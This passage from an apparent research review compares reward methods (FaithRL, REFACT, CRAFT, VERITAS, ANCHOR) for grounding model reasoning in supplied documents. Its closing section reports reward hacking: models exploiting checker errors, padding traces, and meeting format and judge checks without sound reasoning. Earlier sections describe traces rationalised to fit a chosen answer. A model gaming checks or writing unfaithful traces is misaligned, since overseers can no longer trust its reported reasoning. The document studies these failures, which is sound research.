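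This makes the method less flexible. Creswell and colleagues assume that the question has a definite answer and that the text contains everything needed to reach it. In the tower example, the year 1900 appears only in the question, which isn't passed to the inference call. The call would receive "The tower opened in 1899" but no year to subtract 1899 from. Each selected sentence also has to make sense alone, but contracts are full of sentences like "This does not apply to orders placed before that date." The first version ran for a fixed number of steps. The second could stop by itself, but to train all four models its developers needed correct step-by-step solutions, which few real documents come with.

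### How right answers can reinforce bad steps

Most recent attempts to improve grounding leave the model free to write what it likes and change what the training rewards. Many of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several traces for each question. The advantage of trace *i*, with reward rᵢ, is:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

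Training makes the tokens in a trace more probable if the trace's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the basic version, all the tokens in a trace share one advantage.

Suppose a model writes four traces, two of which end in the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right traces get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Every sentence in a trace gets the same advantage. A sentence stating a fact that is not in the document therefore gets +1 if its trace ends in the right answer, while sentences that are grounded in the document get −1 if the trace makes an error in its last line and ends in the wrong one.

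Models often take bad steps before reaching right answers, so rewarding steps that are grounded in the supplied text could matter a lot in practice. Pham and colleagues tested this by training three Qwen3 models, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with an added process reward for grounded steps. The process reward came from a Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on their benchmark's training set. Two model judges then scored how well the steps in new traces were grounded.

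| Model | Training | Exam questions (F1) | Wikipedia questions (F1) | Grounding, Qwen judge | Grounding, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and process rewards | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
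| 4B | Answer and process rewards | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and process rewards | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The problem is clearest in the smallest model, where the answer reward alone raised task scores but lowered the grounding score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the process reward raised grounding to 74.6 and task scores a little further. Xu and colleagues similarly found that distillation improved accuracy but worsened the use of evidence.

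Grounding did not drop at every model size; it fell slightly in the 8B model and rose slightly in the 4B model. The process reward also helped the larger models much less, by at most 2 points over the untrained model.

The grounding scores are partly circular. Three model judges produced the labels used to train the reward model, and one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, also scored the results. The training therefore rewarded steps that this judge would probably rate as grounded. The gains in task scores don't have this weakness, because those scores come from comparing answers with known correct ones.

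### Scoring each sentence

FaithRL, a method by Nie and colleagues, rewards or penalises each sentence of a reasoning trace during training. A grounding checker, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence with the supplied text. A sentence gets +1 if it is grounded and the final answer is right, and −1 otherwise.

When the checker finds an ungrounded sentence, the program cuts the trace just before it and has the model write a new continuation. Both versions count in training. If the original trace earns R and the new one earns Rʳ, the effect is roughly as follows:

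- The shared opening gets (R + Rʳ) / 2.
- The original ending gets −(Rʳ − R) / 2 relative to the opening.
- The new ending gets +(Rʳ − R) / 2 relative to the opening.

Suppose a trace about the tower restates the question and then gives the date as 1889. The program keeps the restatement and has the model write the rest again. This time the model writes 1899 and reaches the answer that the text supports. The restatement gets a reward of 0, the old ending −1 and the new ending +1, so the training signal applies where the two versions differ.

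Rewarding every grounded sentence encourages padding, because a model can earn +1 by repeating something safe. To discourage this, FaithRL compares each new sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 for each time the trace has repeated the earlier one, so the first repeat earns 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated strings of words.

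The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets, comparing FaithRL with GRPO that rewards only the answer.

| Model | Training | Answers grounded | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Answer reward | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 81.3% | 60.2 |
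| Qwen3-0.6B | Answer reward | 80.0% | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | FaithRL | 83.5% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer reward | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

FaithRL did better than answer-only training in every case. Its 24-point lead in F1 on the DeepSeek model probably overstates the benefit, because answer-only training made that model's answers worse. Rewarding right answers should not normally do this, so the comparison may have been weak.

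These figures cover only final answers. To assess the steps, Nie and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to count ungrounded sentences in traces about news articles. In traces that reached the right answer, FaithRL cut the share of ungrounded sentences from 21.0% in the untrained DeepSeek model to 7.5%, and from 8.3% in the untrained Qwen3-1.7B to 5.4%. A different model gave the rewards during training, so the result doesn't depend on that checker. With answer-only training, fewer of the DeepSeek model's traces were fully grounded as training went on, even though its answers became better grounded.

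Most of the benefit seems to come from the new continuations. Without them, only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were grounded, about the same as before training. Without the penalty for similar sentences, 77.9% were still grounded. One explanation is that the model learns only what to avoid from a low score, while a successful new continuation also gives it an example of something better to write.

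### Rewarding quotations that are enough to answer

*REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to restate a fact from the text when a reasoning step needs it. The model puts the restatement, which can be anything from a name to part of a paragraph, between numbered markers. A Gemini model wrote the example traces, using questions for which people had already marked the supporting facts. The researchers hid the relevant passages in novels and journal articles of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the student model had to find them.

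After imitating these examples, the student trained further with rewards for four things. The first two were using the right format and giving the right answer. The third was traceability, which means that the restated material appears among the marked facts. The fourth was answerability, which means that a separate verifier model reaches the right answer from the restated facts alone. For the tower question, a quotation about the paint would be traceable but wouldn't help answer the question, while "The tower opened in 1899" would pass both tests.

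The traceability reward did not help by itself. Adding it to the format and answer rewards lowered average F1 on long documents from 54.8 to 54.4 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 57.5 to 56.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding an answerability reward as well raised the scores to 55.3 and 58.4. The differences are small, but they make sense, because a model can quote the text accurately without quoting anything relevant.

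The trained models also quoted less and wrote shorter traces. After training, the smaller model restated 9 facts per trace instead of 25, and its traces shrank from 969 tokens to 401. Its quotations also matched the marked evidence better (F1 rose from 36.4 to 45.2).

The traceability reward checks only what is between the markers, so a model can quote accurately and still add claims that its quotations don't support. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model is asked which body of water is near George Mills's birthplace. It quotes one passage that gives his birthplace as Deptford and another that puts Deptford on the south bank of the Thames. Both quotations support its answer, but the model then dismisses a smaller river by calling the Thames "the most relevant and prominent water body" there, a claim that appears in none of its quotations.

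### Rewarding the links between parts of a trace

In a method called CRAFT, Liu, Zhang and colleagues had models write a plan, a list of documents, the reasoning and the answer in separate sections. Simple rules reward the format, the choice of documents and the answer. A model judge then makes four checks, each worth a quarter of a further reward:

- The reasoning follows the plan.
- The reasoning cites only the listed documents.
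- The cited documents support the claims in the reasoning.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of traces that passed the judge's overall assessment rose from 58.5% to 83.9% on MuSiQue and from 76.9% to 96.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The share of exactly right answers rose from 35.8% to 53.1% on MuSiQue and from 57.9% to 78.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The judge's reward contributed little of this, adding only 1.5 to 2.3 points across all the versions of the format. When the researchers trained the model with only the rule-based rewards, 82.0% and 94.7% of traces still passed. A reward for picking the right documents and getting the answer right seems to account for most of it, at least on datasets where people have marked which documents are relevant, as they wouldn't have for a new set of contracts.

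VERITAS applies similar checks to models that search for their own evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines three links in such a model's trace. A search query should address something the model has just written that it needs to know. The thinking after a search should use the results properly. The final answer should follow from the last block of thinking.

In existing search models, the second link, from retrieved text to thinking, was the weak one. On HotpotQA, a judge found that Search-R1's thinking made proper use of the retrieved text only 56.4% of the time, although 81.7% of its queries fitted the thinking before them. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave no reward for the first link, from thinking to query, and gave the other two small weights of 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 1 for a right answer.

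Training with the reward for using retrieved text raised the score for that use from 60.8% to 69.7%, averaged over seven datasets, and the share of exactly right answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The score for using retrieved text rose from 76.2% to 93.3% on a set of ordinary search questions, but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model has to combine facts from several pages. Adding the reward for the third link made little further difference.

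### When step rewards don't work

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report that no process reward they tried was effective. In one of their two sets of artificial problems, the model must work out the price of a dish from statements such as "A crab cake at Harvest Table costs 17 dollars", most of which compare the prices of two dishes. Half of these problems lack a necessary statement, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the other set, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules.

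The researchers tried several ways of dividing traces into steps and of combining step rewards with answer rewards. The step rewards came from a model judge, from matching the intermediate prices against the correct ones, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal for any of three small models. The researchers also found that a plausible reward for one kind of problem didn't carry over to the other.

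This is a counterexample, but it takes up half a page in an appendix and has no scores, so it is hard to tell how close any design came. The problems were also very hard for these models, and the best of them solved about 10% of the price problems before training. A process reward selects among steps that the model already writes, so there is little to select from if the model almost never gets far along a correct path. The process reward in *GRACE* improved scores on exam questions that also require deduction, so deduction itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

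Rewarding only the answer also failed. On the price problems, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. This avoided unsupported claims and was correct on every problem with a missing statement, but it was wrong on all the others. Once every trace in a group gets the same reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero and the model has nothing left to learn from.

The method that worked, ANCHOR, adds a correct trace to every group, so that the model's own attempts are always compared with a good example. Accuracy on the price problems rose from 50.0% to 99.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, but only to 65.7% and 60.6% for the other two models. Like FaithRL's new continuations, ANCHOR gives the model something better to write, but it requires a complete correct solution to each problem. Software can produce one for an artificial puzzle, but usually not for a question about a contract.

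### Grounding rewards and process faithfulness

Training a model to ground its trace better in the document does not necessarily make the trace a better account of how the model reached its answer. The rewards in these experiments compare the trace with the document, or one part of the trace with another. Trace B in the tower example would receive the full reward, even though the model adopted the user's guess and wrote steps to fit it. A model could also learn to choose an answer first and then find quotations that support it, and its rewards would be just as high. Liu, Zhang and colleagues state that by faithfulness they mean a property of the written trace, and they make no claim about the computation behind it.

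Some evidence suggests that this training makes answers depend more on the document. Jin and colleagues tested their models with counterfactual documents. On questions that needed one fact, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the remembered answer in 13.1% of cases, down from 20.8% before training, and the answer in the edited text in 65.6%, up from 48.4%. Paired-document training targets this dependence more directly. The counterfactual tests show which source the answer followed, but not whether the model used the steps it wrote.

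Jin and colleagues also found that the right answer was more predictable after their models' traces than after those of other methods. This is evidence of what Jia and colleagues call sufficiency, meaning that the trace contains what someone would need to reach the answer. None of the results for grounding rewards described here test necessity, or whether the model's answer depends on the trace, because none come from experiments that corrupt the trace. Selection-Inference has a better claim to process faithfulness because its structure forces it to derive the answer from the written steps.

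### Pleasing the checker

Any checker makes mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit them. HHEM-2.1 missed about one error in six when Nie and colleagues compared it with human labels. If a model produces a kind of ungrounded sentence that the checker usually passes, the reward will encourage more sentences like it. The padding that FaithRL penalises is a milder version of the same problem, because those sentences are grounded but don't help.

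Zhou and colleagues believe they saw reward hacking when they rewarded the use of retrieved text from the start of training. The model's score for using the text reached 76.6%, but only 43.3% of its answers were exactly right. When they rewarded only answers for the first pass through the data and then phased in the reward for using the text, the figures were 69.7% and 44.7%. The first result may be partly reward hacking, but 43.3% is about what the model scored without any reward for using the text, and some of the extra 7 points in text use could be real improvement.

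Other researchers had trained a version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting. It got slightly more answers right than the ordinary version (43.6% against 43.1%), but its score for using retrieved text was much lower (36.3% against 60.8%). The answer appeared in its last block of thinking only 15.0% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the ordinary version. Its traces had all the right sections but contained very little reasoning, and the model often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found.

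By the end of training, the smallest model trained with CRAFT, which had half a billion parameters, earned 97% of the available reward for format and 88% of the judge's reward, but only 7% of the reward for right answers. On test questions, the same judge's overall assessment passed fewer than 2% of the model's traces. The judge's reward and its overall assessment use different criteria, so they needn't match, but the wide gap suggests that the model had learned to satisfy the separate checks without producing a sound argument.

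It also matters which traces people use to validate a checker. Zhou and colleagues found 91% agreement between their reward model and human labels on 100 examples, but the examples came from Search-R1, before any training against that reward model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by having people label 500 traces from the model they had already trained. Agreement was again above 90% on whether the cited documents supported the reasoning, but the judge passed 25 of the 108 traces that annotators failed on this point, almost a quarter.
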